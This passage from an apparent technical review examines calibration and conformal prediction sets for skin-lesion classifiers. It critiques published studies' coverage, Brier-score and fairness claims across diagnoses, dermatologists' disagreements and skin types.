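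Both scores are proper, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probabilities. But neither is a pure measure of calibration. When many cases share the same probability, the Brier score splits into three terms. For the question of whether the top diagnosis is right, with overall accuracy $a$, the split is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b-a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

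If the images in the worked example have confidences of exactly 0.95 and 0.70, this gives 0.0025 − 0.0054 + 0.1344 = 0.1315. Perfect calibration would lower the score by only 2%. Raising the accuracy to 90% would lower it far more, because the uncertainty term would fall to 0.09. A lower Brier score is therefore weak evidence of better calibration unless the paper also reports the separate terms. Networks rarely give two images exactly the same probability, so in practice calculating these terms requires bins too.

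### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues popularised a simple repair for overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides all the scores of a trained network by one number, $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With $T = 2$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 51%, 31% and 19% instead of 67%, 24% and 9%. Engineers choose the $T$ that minimises log loss on held-out images. The order of the diagnoses stays the same for every image, so accuracy doesn't change.

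Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins and found that temperature scaling cut it from 9.2% to 1.9% on photographs of 200 bird species. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fitted a full matrix raised that network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out images. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2019 evaluation that found temperature-scaled networks less well calibrated than reported. Binned measures are known to risk understating calibration error in this way.

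A single temperature can't correct errors in opposite directions. In the worked example, $T > 1$ would bring the 95% confidences closer to the accuracy of 90%, but it would also lower the 70% confidences, which are already too low. It also can't correct overconfidence about one diagnosis without changing the confidences for other diagnoses. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images come from the same distribution as the test images, so a temperature fitted at one clinic may be wrong at another.

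Temperature scaling does not change conformal prediction sets when there are only two diagnoses, because dividing the scores by $T$ keeps all pairs of image and diagnosis in the same order. With more diagnoses the order can change, and the sets may get larger or smaller.

### Checks for prediction sets

For prediction sets, the basic checks are coverage and mean set size. At the same coverage, smaller sets are better. Researchers also report coverage within groups of cases and the singleton rate, which is the share of sets with exactly one diagnosis. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 lesions with a 90% coverage target.

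| Group | Lesions | True diagnosis in set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Sets with one diagnosis | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Sets with two | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Sets with three | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Naevi | 850 | 790 | 93% |
| Melanomas | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Other diagnoses | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The mean set size is 1.4, and 70% of the sets contain a single label. Overall coverage is exactly on target, but the sets miss a quarter of the melanomas. Coverage by set size matters because the doctor can see the size. A doctor who reads a set of three as a sign of caution would expect it to contain the true label at least as often as a set of one, but here it does so less often.

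The rescue rate is the share of wrong top answers for which the set still contains the true diagnosis. If the top diagnosis is right for 820 of these lesions, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 80 of the other 180, a rescue rate of 44%. Hu, Tripodi and colleagues measured the rate in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) on four breast and lung cancer tasks, using tissue slides and gene activity. They found rescue rates between 72.6% and 87.3% at a 90% coverage target, and called this a meaningful safety net.

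But if every set includes the top diagnosis, the rescue rate follows from two numbers that papers already report:

$$\text{rescue rate} = \frac{\text{coverage} - \text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}.$$

The four published rates match this formula to within rounding. At a fixed coverage, a worse classifier gets a higher rescue rate because there are more errors to rescue. Hu and colleagues' highest rate was for the site of a lung biopsy, where accuracy was 46%. The average set held 2.6 labels and only 1.4% of sets held a single label, so a doctor would learn little from most of them.

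A fairer comparison is with labels added at random. For breast cancer subtypes, the sets averaged two of the four labels and included the correct one in 72.6% of the cases where the classifier's top answer was wrong. Adding one random label to each top answer would include the correct one in about a third of those cases, so the classifier's ranking contained useful information.

### How noisy measured coverage is

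Measured coverage varies from one test set to another. With $n$ independent test cases and a true coverage of $c$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

At 95% coverage, the standard error of measured coverage is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 test cases and 3.4 points for 42. These figures treat the threshold as fixed, so they don't include the additional variation between calibration sets.

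A test set with only 42 melanomas would not be unusual, and one that small can hide a serious shortfall in coverage. If the prediction sets have a true coverage of 95% for melanomas, they should miss about two of the 42, but there is a 16% chance that they miss four or more, which would put measured coverage at about 90% or less. If their true coverage is only 90%, there is about a 20% chance that they miss two or fewer and appear to meet the 95% target. Reducing the standard error of measured coverage to one percentage point takes 475 melanomas when true coverage is 95%.

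Coverage estimates are nearly meaningless for rarer diagnoses. Xu and colleagues' test set has only eight dermatofibromas, so each one changes the coverage for that diagnosis by 12.5 percentage points. A paper that reports coverage for each diagnosis should give the number of cases or an interval next to each percentage.

### A good result on one check, a bad one on another

A program could ignore the image and give every lesion in ISIC 2020 a 1.8% chance of melanoma, which is the share of melanomas in the collection. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. Conformal prediction with the threshold score and a 95% target would return the set "benign" for every lesion, with 98.2% coverage and the smallest possible non-empty sets. But the program would miss every melanoma. The discrimination term of the Brier score would reveal this because it would be zero, as would coverage by diagnosis,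 which would be 0% for melanoma.

Prediction sets can also be valid when the probabilities are badly wrong. Multiplying a two-diagnosis network's scores by ten turns a 60–40 split into 98–2, but the sets stay the same after recalibration, as they do with temperature scaling. A program that lists all eight diagnoses for every lesion has full coverage in every group and a rescue rate of 100%.

Trained networks show milder versions of this. Guo and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100, and for part of the training its log loss got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. In Lechuga López and colleagues' study, giving more weight to rare conditions during training worsened one model's ECE from 2.1% to 4.9%, but the model became better at separating patients with and without a condition when it set aside its most uncertain cases. The score for this, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.705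 to 0.764, although the gain varied a lot between conditions.

### What counts as the truth when dermatologists disagree

Every check so far compares the classifier with a recorded diagnosis. Many of the skin lesions pictured were never biopsied, so their recorded diagnosis is the opinion of one or more doctors.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) shows a lesion for which six dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses. Five listed melanoma and four listed haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. A common rule for combining such lists gives a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, with tied diagnoses sharing the points. Under this rule, haemangioma gets 33% of the points and melanoma gets 27%. A benchmark that keeps only the top diagnosis would label the lesion haemangioma,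 so it would count "melanoma" as an error and could count a prediction set without melanoma as correct.

Their collection covers 419 skin conditions. They used statistical models to draw many plausible versions of the dermatologists' combined opinion, assuming different levels of trust in the dermatologists, and counted how often the top-ranked condition changed. In at least a quarter of the cases, the top-ranked condition was clearly uncertain. A classifier's top-three accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which version was treated as the truth. Many cases remained uncertain even when the conditions were grouped into low, medium and high risk, so even accuracy on high-risk cases has no clear meaning in this collection.

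More careful labelling would probably not settle most of these cases. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most disputed ones attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to mistakes by colleagues. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

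Researchers often drop unclear cases instead. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases, each photographed by the patient and reviewed by three dermatologists. All three judged the images good enough to grade in only 318 cases. Calibration measured on such a subset may not hold for the other 398.

The same problem affects the conformal guarantee, which applies to whatever labels the calibration set contains. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, using 1,949 cases from the same 419-condition task. They calibrated ordinary conformal sets on the winning diagnoses, with a target coverage of 73% to match the classifier's top-three accuracy. They then measured how well each set covered the dermatologists' opinions by adding up the share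 of points held by the diagnoses in it. For the lesion above, a set with only haemangioma would score 33%. The average was 62%, 11 percentage points below the target.

To address this, they draw several labels for each calibration image in proportion to the points. Ten draws for that lesion might include three haemangiomas and three melanomas. They then set the threshold from the scores of all the drawn labels. With ten draws per image, coverage of the dermatologists' opinions rose to 73% on average, and the mean set size rose from 2.66 to 4.57. The increases show how much uncertainty the winning labels left out, but sets of four or five conditions are harder to use.

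The guaranteed coverage is lower than the measured coverage. Ten labels for one image are not ten exchangeable cases, so the proof guarantees only $1-2\alpha$ coverage, which is 46% for a 73% target. Drawing one label per image restores the $1-\alpha$ guarantee, but coverage then depends more on which labels are drawn. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a different statistic to guarantee $1-\alpha$ coverage with several labels per image.

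Ordinary sets sometimes include the minority opinion anyway. An abstract in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV26 Schedule of Events* describes a classifier for skin biopsies whose sets contained the consensus diagnosis in 89.8% of 407 cases. Five pathologists split three to two on 56 cases, and the sets also contained the minority diagnosis in 64.3% of these. With so few cases, the standard error is about six points.

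*SkinCON* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public record of disagreement about skin images. Ren and colleagues collected 937,167 judgments of the 25,331 training images in ISIC 2019 from 10,509 participants. Each image has about 37 judgments, which give a distribution of answers over the eight diagnoses. They released these distributions and used them to train a network to match both the spread of human answers and the recorded label.

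However, most of the participants were medical students. The most popular answer matched the recorded diagnosis for 61.9% of images. Ren and colleagues compare this with 12.5% for random guessing among eight diagnoses, but always answering "naevus" would be right for about 51% of the images. The students' own accuracy was 56.2%.

The distributions therefore show which images confuse people with some medical training, not how often lesions with a given appearance are cancerous. If 30% of students call a lesion a melanoma, the chance that a biopsy would find one could be much higher or lower. A network trained to match the students' answers may also learn their mistakes.

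## What have studies of the combination on skin images found?

Few studies have applied Bayesian estimates and conformal prediction together to skin images. The best headline figures come from *CutisAI*, a January 2026 paper by Kaushik and Kaushik, which reports that its prediction sets reach the 95% target while two standard networks fall well short. But these figures are little help in judging what the Bayesian part adds.

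### The CutisAI classifier

Kaushik and Kaushik start from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and add six transformer layers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. A further module describes the topology of a lesion, such as how many connected pieces and loops its pigment forms. The training loss includes a term that they call a Bayesian uncertainty regulariser. After training, they compute conformal sets with the threshold score and α = 0.05. Their results on HAM10000 were:

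| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.3% | 0.081 | 0.066 | 87% |
| ViT-Base (a vision transformer) | 91.0% | 0.072 | 0.058 | 89% |
| CutisAI | 94.8% | 0.043 | 0.031 | 95% |

They also removed parts of the classifier to see what each contributed. Without the topology module, accuracy fell by 3.6 points and the ECE rose by 0.015. Without the step they call Bayesian–conformal calibration, the share of sets that missed the true diagnosis rose from 5% to 12%.

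### Coverage that the top diagnosis nearly supplies

CutisAI's top diagnosis is right for 94.8% of the images. Always returning only that diagnosis would therefore give 94.8% coverage with one label per set. Kaushik and Kaushik mention an 8:1 split between training and test images, which would leave about 1,100 test images. With that many images, the difference between 94.8% and 95% coverage is two images, or at most eight if the coverage was 95.5% before rounding.

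The paper does not report set sizes, so readers cannot tell whether nearly all the sets contain a single diagnosis or whether they contain four or five for every difficult lesion and still rarely include the right one when the top diagnosis is wrong.

The figures for the two standard networks are stranger. ResNet-50's top diagnosis is right for 89.3% of the images, but its sets contain the true diagnosis for only 87%. Coverage could not be lower than accuracy if every set included the top diagnosis, so the program must have left out a correct top diagnosis for about 2% of the images. The same is true of ViT-Base.

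Conformal sets can leave out the top diagnosis, but a conformal step with a 95% target should give any network about 95% coverage, whatever its accuracy. With 1,100 test images, the standard error is 0.7 points, so chance can't explain a shortfall of eight points unless the calibration set was tiny. Ordinary credible sets don't explain the shortfall either, because they always include the top diagnosis. Kaushik and Kaushik don't say how they built the sets for these two networks.

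The standard networks most likely had no working conformal step. If so, the rise from 87% to 95% came from conformal calibration, which could also have been applied to ResNet-50, and is no evidence that the Bayesian part helped.

The removal experiment has a similar problem. Without the Bayesian–conformal step, the system missed 12% of the true diagnoses, which means 88% coverage. Conformal calibration does not change which diagnosis ranks first, so accuracy could have stayed near 94.8% without the step. If it did, listing only the top diagnosis would have missed 5.2%, almost as few as with the whole step. Accuracy might instead have been lower, because averaging over several networks can raise it, but the paper gives no accuracy for the reduced version. Because the experiment removed the Bayesian and conformal parts together, it can't show what either contributed.

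### Which Brier score is it?

The Brier score of 0.031 depends on a definition that Kaushik and Kaushik leave open. Suppose it is the sum over all diagnoses. When the top diagnosis is wrong, the true one has a probability of at most 50%, because another diagnosis has at least as much. The score for that image is lowest when the two have 50% each:

$$(1-0.5)^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5.$$

The average score therefore cannot be lower than half the error rate. With 5.2% errors the minimum is 0.026, so 0.031 is only just possible. A wrong answer given with confidence $b$ adds at least $2b^2$. Even if the network were 100% confident in every right answer, its average confidence in wrong answers could be no more than about 55%, since $0.052 \times 2 \times 0.55^2$ is about 0.031. To score 0.031, the network would have to be nearly certain when it was right and nearly undecided when it was wrong, which would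 be very unusual.

Dividing the sum by the number of diagnoses, as many papers do, doesn't give the reported score either. Each wrong answer adds at most 2 to the sum, so the errors contribute at most 0.104 to the average. The ECE of 0.043 limits how unsure the network can be of its right answers, so these contribute at most 0.095. The total is therefore at most 0.199, and dividing it by seven diagnoses gives at most 0.028, which is less than the reported score.

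The figures are more plausible if the score measures only whether the top diagnosis is right. In that case, average confidence in wrong answers could be as high as 77%. Higher accuracy could then account for the whole improvement over ResNet-50, because the uncertainty term $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy, falls more (from 0.096 to 0.049) than the Brier score does (from 0.066 to 0.031).

The lower ECE is better evidence of improved calibration. However, the comparison does not include a ResNet-50 with temperature scaling, which takes almost no extra computation. The removal experiments also don't isolate the effect of the Bayesian part on the ECE.

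### What else is missing from CutisAI

Kaushik and Kaushik call the classifier's output a Bayesian posterior predictive, but they do not say how they approximated it. They list a dropout rate of 0.3 but no number of samples, so it is unclear whether the classifier averages several networks. The probabilities could come from one ordinary network trained with dropout.

The size of the calibration set is also missing. It matters more than usual here because the threshold formula lacks the $n+1$ correction, and this omission lowers coverage more when the calibration set is small. Calibration error on validation images determined when training stopped. If the same images were also used to set the conformal threshold, the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

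The paper's count of images by diagnosis does not match HAM10000. The count adds up to 19,000 images, including 560 dermatofibromas and 1,230 squamous cell carcinomas. HAM10000 has 10,015 images, including 115 dermatofibromas, and no separate class for squamous cell carcinoma. The study also used ISIC 2020 and the PH2 collection, but ISIC 2020 alone has 33,126 images, which is more than the paper's total.

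The accuracy Kaushik and Kaushik report may be too high. On HAM10000, Mobiny and colleagues reached only about 84% and Xu and colleagues about 85%, and both groups kept training lesions out of their test sets. A better network could explain part of the difference. But Kaushik and Kaushik describe balancing their split by diagnosis and don't mention keeping photographs of the same lesion together. If lesions from the training set also appeared in both the calibration and test sets, measured coverage would still look right and would fall only when the classifier was used on new patients.

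The paper describes the uncertainty estimates as reliable across lesion subtypes and skin types, and the loss of coverage on other collections as small, but gives no coverage figures to support these claims. It also reports that the classifier correctly identified melanomas without pigment, but not how many there were. HAM10000 excludes lesions with no pigment at all, so any such cases probably came from another source.

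### Credible sets that missed their target

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on Fitzpatrick17k, in an appendix to their work on cost-aware prediction sets. They used EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, and treated only its last-layer weights as uncertain. They gave each of these weights a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and approximated the posterior by variational inference. For each image, they drew 100 samples from the approximate posterior, averaged the probabilities and built a 90% credible set.

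The credible sets missed the 90% coverage target. The researchers then used the running total of the averaged probabilities as a conformal score, following APS. Calibration restored the coverage, as the theory predicts. The experiment shows that the credible sets' lack of a coverage guarantee is a practical problem on skin photographs, at least with this posterior.

The size of the failure is harder to judge, because the paper plots the results and gives no coverage figures in the text. The corrected coverage should be fairly stable, because with about 4,100 calibration images, its standard deviation from one calibration set to another would be about half a percentage point.

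The experiment also doesn't show whether the Bayesian layer was worth adding. The Bayesian network trained for 25 passes through the data in batches of 64 images, while the ordinary network trained for 120 passes in batches of 256, so any difference between their conformal sets could come from the training. The ordinary network left plenty of room for improvement, since it was right for 37% of the images and its standard conformal sets averaged 42 of the 114 conditions. The paper doesn't report a comparable average for the Bayesian network.

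### An ensemble that favours its most confident member

Zoravar (2025), in *Entropy-Aware Skin Lesion Classification via Conformal Ensemble of Vision Transformers*, combined three networks already trained on everyday photographs (ViT, Swin and DeiT). Zoravar kept their existing layers fixed and trained new final layers on half of HAM10000, with synthetic images added for the rarer diagnoses. Another 20% of the images were used for validation, 20% for calibration and 10% (about 1,000 images) for testing.

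For each image, the network with the lowest entropy gets a weight of 0.8 and the other two get 0.1 each. Zoravar chose these weights by trial and error. They are not posterior probabilities, and using them hides much of the disagreement that a Bayesian average would preserve. In the earlier example, three networks gave lesion B melanoma probabilities of 95%, 75% and 10%. A plain average is 60%, but the entropy rule gives 85% because it favors the first network. If that network is confidently wrong, the other two can do little to correct the result.

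The conformal part partly works in the opposite direction by raising the threshold for images with high entropy:

$$\tau_{\text{adjusted}}(x) = \tau + \lambda\,\frac{H(x)}{H_{\max}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the usual threshold, $H(x)$ is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the program computes $\tau$ in the ordinary way and $\lambda$ is positive, the adjustment can only add diagnoses to the set, so coverage cannot fall below the guaranteed level and will probably exceed it. Recomputing the threshold from adjusted scores would remove the excess.

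The ensemble was the most accurate model and had the smallest APS sets. The last column below combines the two averages according to each model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Set size, right answers | Set size, wrong answers | Set size, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 83.9% | 1.38 | 2.82 | 1.61 |
| DeiT | 89.1% | 1.13 | 2.38 | 1.26 |
| Swin | 90.1% | 1.15 | 2.25 | 1.26 |
| Ensemble | 94.3% | 1.05 | 1.90 | 1.10 |

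None of the results tables gives the coverage of these sets. If every set includes the top diagnosis, the figures are consistent with coverage from 94% to 99% for the ensemble and from 90% to 100% for Swin. The ensemble's smaller sets could therefore reflect a real gain or just lower coverage. A graph in the thesis plots coverage against set size, with APS coverage levelling off above 95% at about three labels, but it doesn't show the coverage of sets that average 1.1 labels.

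The thesis also lacks a comparison with a plain average of the same three networks, or with the entropy-weighted ensemble using an ordinary threshold. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the entropy rules helped or whether any average of these networks would have done as well.

### Dropout, evidence and conformal sets side by side

In an earlier study from the same research group, *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification*, Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran (2023) compared Monte Carlo dropout, evidential learning and conformal prediction as alternatives on HAM10000, all with ResNet-18. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran 1,000 passes per image and used the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty. Evidential learning, like Hoblos and colleagues' method, works with amounts of evidence. Its uncertainty is the number of diagnoses divided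 by the sum of the evidence and that number. With seven diagnoses and 93 units of evidence, the uncertainty is 7/(93 + 7), or 0.07.

They then compared the average uncertainty of right and wrong answers on 1,103 test images. The last column shows the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the two groups, calculated roughly from their figures.

| Method | Accuracy | Uncertainty, right answers | Uncertainty, wrong answers | Gap in standard deviations |
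|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.8% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| Evidential learning | 85.7% | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Conformal prediction (APS) | 86.7% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.6 |

Fayyad and colleagues concluded that conformal prediction was best, largely because it gave wrong answers high uncertainty. But the three methods' uncertainty scales are not comparable. The variance of a single probability cannot exceed 0.25, so dropout could not have produced a value like 0.79. Relative to the spread of each method's own values, dropout separated right from wrong answers best on HAM10000 and on a set of blood cell images, while evidential learning did best on Dermofit, a smaller collection of skin images.

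The conformal values are almost exactly the average set sizes, 2.84 and 5.54, divided by seven. These sets are large for a 90% target, given that the top diagnosis alone is right 86.7% of the time. RAPS reduced the averages to 1.19 and 2.35. The study reports overall averages of 4.19 for APS and 1.77 for RAPS, but these are midpoints, which would be correct only if half the answers were wrong. Weighting by accuracy gives about 3.2 and 1.3.

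APS sets from Zoravar's ViT averaged 1.6 diagnoses on the same collection, although the network was less accurate. A difference that large probably comes from how the two studies built their sets or from different coverage levels, so set sizes from separate papers can't show which network is better.

Fayyad and colleagues also tested their HAM10000 networks on Dermofit, which has the same seven diagnoses but comes from different equipment. They report in the text that conformal prediction gave every image high uncertainty and that dropout did worst, but their table shows the opposite, with 0.86 for dropout and 0.08 for conformal prediction. Since 0.86 is too high for the variance of a single probability, the two rows are probably reversed. The conformal sets would then have averaged six of the seven diagnoses. A doctor could tell from sets that large that the classifier cannot classify the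 image reliably, but could rule out only about one diagnosis.

Fayyad and colleagues did not use the averaged dropout probabilities as the conformal score, although their experiment had everything needed to do so.

### Other imaging fields

Researchers who grade diabetic eye disease have also tended to treat Bayesian and conformal methods as alternatives. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (2026) presents conformal sets as a way to provide the coverage guarantee that Monte Carlo dropout and similar methods lack. In dermatology and pathology, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* used single networks, citing earlier work that found them competitive enough with ensembles and dropout.

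An October 2026 study of white blood cells does combine Bayesian estimates with conformal sets. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) averaged the predictions of three small convolutional networks with 20 dropout passes, applied temperature scaling and then computed conformal sets. Their 16,027 images came from 78 patients, and they kept each patient's images in one part of the data split. The ensemble correctly classified about 99% of the 3,205 test images, and temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 2.3% to 0.8%.

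Coverage was 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. These shortfalls are small, especially as the calibration images came from only about six patients and the test images from 16. Mehmood and colleagues report them and do not claim to have met the targets.

The coverage targets are too low for this classifier. Listing only the top answer would give about 99% coverage, so at the 80% target the program must have left out a correct top answer for at least 19% of the images. Conformal prediction would be more useful with a target above 99%, where the sets would have to include extra labels for the cells that the ensemble gets wrong. The coverage figures are for the full system, so they don't show what dropout or the extra networks contributed.

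The most useful study design comes from general image classification. *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction* (Scemama and Kapusta, 2023) compared ordinary training with deep ensembles, variational inference, a Laplace approximation and a sampling method based on simulated physical motion. It tested each method with and without conformal prediction and measured coverage on images from outside the training distribution.

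Studies on skin images have found that the conformal step can help or hurt on unfamiliar images, depending on the network's confidence. If an underconfident network's 95% credible sets cover 98% of the calibration images, conformal calibration shrinks the sets to bring coverage down to 95%. This removes a margin that might have helped on unfamiliar images. If the network is overconfident, calibration enlarges the sets and may improve coverage on unfamiliar images too. A better posterior could therefore change how well conformal sets maintain coverage under a distribution shift, even when average coverage on familiar images stays the same.

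### A test that would show added value

A convincing test would apply the same conformal score to the same network with and without the Bayesian part, then compare the two versions at equal coverage. None of the skin studies above reports such a comparison.

The right single network to compare against depends on the method. For Monte Carlo dropout, it is the same trained network with dropout switched off. For a Laplace approximation, it is the network at the trained weights, and for an ensemble, it is one of the members. Variational inference needs a separate ordinary network, trained on the same images until it reaches its best validation result. Otherwise the comparison may only show that one network was trained better. The single network should also get temperature scaling, because a clinic would have little reason to run five networks to fix a problem that one extra number can solve.

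The versions' measured coverage will differ slightly by chance, even with a separate threshold for each. If one version covers 94% with 1.3 diagnoses per set and the other covers 95% with 1.4, the sizes alone don't show which is better. Researchers can repeat the calculation for a range of coverage targets and compare set sizes where measured coverage is the same. They should also repeat the training and the calibration. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* is a good example of this, with five trained networks and ten random calibration sets for each.

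A moderately sized test set is enough to measure the difference in average set size, because both versions classify the same lesions. If their sets differ by one diagnosis on 10% of 1,000 lesions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.01 diagnoses. A gain of 0.05 would be easy to detect.

Better coverage of melanoma is harder to establish. A test set of 1,000 images with the HAM10000 mix has about 111 melanomas, and there might be ten for which only one version's set contains melanoma. If the Bayesian version were right on seven of those ten, two equally good versions would still produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If the Bayesian version really is right in 70% of such cases, a test would need about 50 of them to have a good chance of showing it, which means roughly 500 melanomas, or nearly half of all the melanoma images in HAM10000.

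## Does coverage hold for rare cancers, darker skin and other hospitals?

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all patients, and good coverage for most of them can hide poor coverage for a few. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker give an invented example of a skin clinic where 95% of the patients are white and 5% are black. The prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients. Overall coverage is still above a 90% target:

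$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 62\% = 90.5\%.$$

A black patient at this clinic is nearly five times as likely as a white patient to get a set that leaves out the true diagnosis.

### What a 90% average permits

The guarantee allows even larger gaps. If a group makes up a share $\delta$ of all patients, its coverage can fall to $1-\alpha/\delta$, or to zero if $\delta$ is no larger than $\alpha$. Melanomas make up 11% of HAM10000, so sets with 90% coverage overall could miss nine in ten melanomas. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where a 95% guarantee holds even though every prediction for patients under 25 is wrong, because higher coverage for older patients makes up the difference.

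Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee that holds for each patient individually, though patients would prefer one. The calibration set almost certainly contains no image identical to the new patient's. A method that must work for every conceivable population has to allow for one that differs only in the diagnosis for images identical to this one. The calibration data would look the same in either population, so the method can keep its guarantee only by nearly always listing every possible diagnosis.

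Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could give a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the subgroup is defined. A crude way to do this is to raise the overall target to 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell within one such subgroup, they would affect 0.5% of all patients and so at most 5% of the subgroup. But 99.5% sets are much larger than 95% sets. For numerical outcomes, such as a fall in blood pressure, Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method does essentially better than this crude one.

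A clinic can get more useful guarantees if it names the groups in advance or accepts some assumptions. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that assumes the conformal scores follow a mixture of distributions.

### Moles and melanomas

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker measured how uneven coverage is in practice. They trained five ResNet-34 networks to distinguish seven skin diagnoses in HAM10000 and five to sort small patches of tissue in CAMELYON17 into tumour and normal, then built APS sets for both tasks. Each skin calibration set had 500 images drawn at random from 967 validation images, and each tissue calibration set had 1,000 patches. They drew ten calibration sets for each network and averaged the results. On new images from the same sources, the networks classified 77.8% of skin images and 97.6% of tissue patches correctly.

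Overall coverage on these images matched the targets. On HAM10000, however, coverage was above the target for naevi and below it for all six other diagnoses, including melanoma. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker plot these results without stating the percentages. Naevi make up 67% of the collection, so if overall coverage were 90% and the sets covered 96% of naevi, for example, coverage of the other images would average 78%.

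This can happen even if a network's probabilities are exactly right, as with the program that gave every lesion in ISIC 2020 a 1.8% chance of melanoma. Better probabilities alone would not fix it, because the sets would have to include melanoma for lesions about 98% likely to be harmless.

### Skin type, age and sex

In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues tried to equalise coverage across skin types by giving each type its own threshold. They first interviewed two radiologists, a neurologist and a clinical fellow about how they might use prediction sets. The interviews suggested using them to "rule out" dangerous conditions and "rule in" critical ones. Stroke patients, for example, have a CT scan to rule out a bleed in the brain before they receive a clot-dissolving drug, which would make a bleed much worse. In a crowded emergency department,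 doctors could rule in critical conditions so that staff can see the sickest patients first and send healthy ones home.

Lu and colleagues tested both uses on Fitzpatrick17k, treating 11 malignant conditions as critical and the other 103 as non-critical. For rule-in, they counted how often the set for a malignant case contained the true condition. For rule-out, they counted how often the set for a non-critical case contained no malignant condition. At coverage targets above 60%, the conformal methods did no better on either measure than ordinary credible sets built from rescaled softmax probabilities.

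A good rule-out score is little evidence of safety, since a program that never listed a malignant condition would get a perfect score. A doctor needs to know how often a patient with cancer gets a set with no malignant conditions in it. The rule-in measure puts an upper limit on that rate, because a set that contains the true malignant condition can't be free of malignant conditions.

Lu and colleagues compared skin types using a ResNet-18 network and averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows the average difference between pairs of skin types when APS uses one threshold for everyone and when it uses a separate threshold for each type.

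| Coverage target | Coverage gap, one threshold | Coverage gap, separate thresholds | Set-size gap, one threshold | Set-size gap, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 points | 2.5 points | 3.7 conditions | 10.0 conditions |
| 80% | 3.1 points | 2.8 points | 3.1 conditions | 7.4 conditions |
| 70% | 4.8 points | 3.1 points | 8.2 conditions | 43.8 conditions |
| 60% | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.7 conditions | 20.2 conditions |
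| 50% | 6.7 points | 5.6 points | 2.6 conditions | 9.9 conditions |

Separate thresholds reduced the coverage gap at the lower targets but not at 90%, the only one of these targets that a clinic might consider. The gap at 90% could be mostly due to chance. About 4% of the photographs show type 6 skin, the darkest. If a fifth of the collection were used for testing, the test set would include roughly 130 type 6 images, and the standard error of their coverage would be 2.6 percentage points.

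The separate thresholds also made set sizes much less equal, and patients with the lightest and darkest skin got the longest lists. Lu and colleagues see this as a useful signal that the network is less certain about these patients, and suggest that having so few training images is a problem for type 6. That is a fair reading, but even with equal coverage, the classifier gives less help to a patient whose list is ten conditions longer.

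Equal coverage across skin types also doesn't show that the sets catch cancer equally well in each. About 10% of the images of type 6 skin, the darkest, show a malignant condition. That is roughly 66 images across 11 conditions, an average of six per condition, which is too few to measure melanoma coverage on this skin type, let alone calibrate for it.

Some newer classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on many images. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) used Google's Derm Foundation, which turns a skin image into a list of numbers that a much smaller network can classify. They trained one small network on ISIC 2019, whose patients are mostly white, and another on 12,209 clinical photographs of Asian patients from the Asan Medical Centre. Overall accuracy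 was similar, at 70.3% and 68.8%, but accuracy varied widely between diagnoses.

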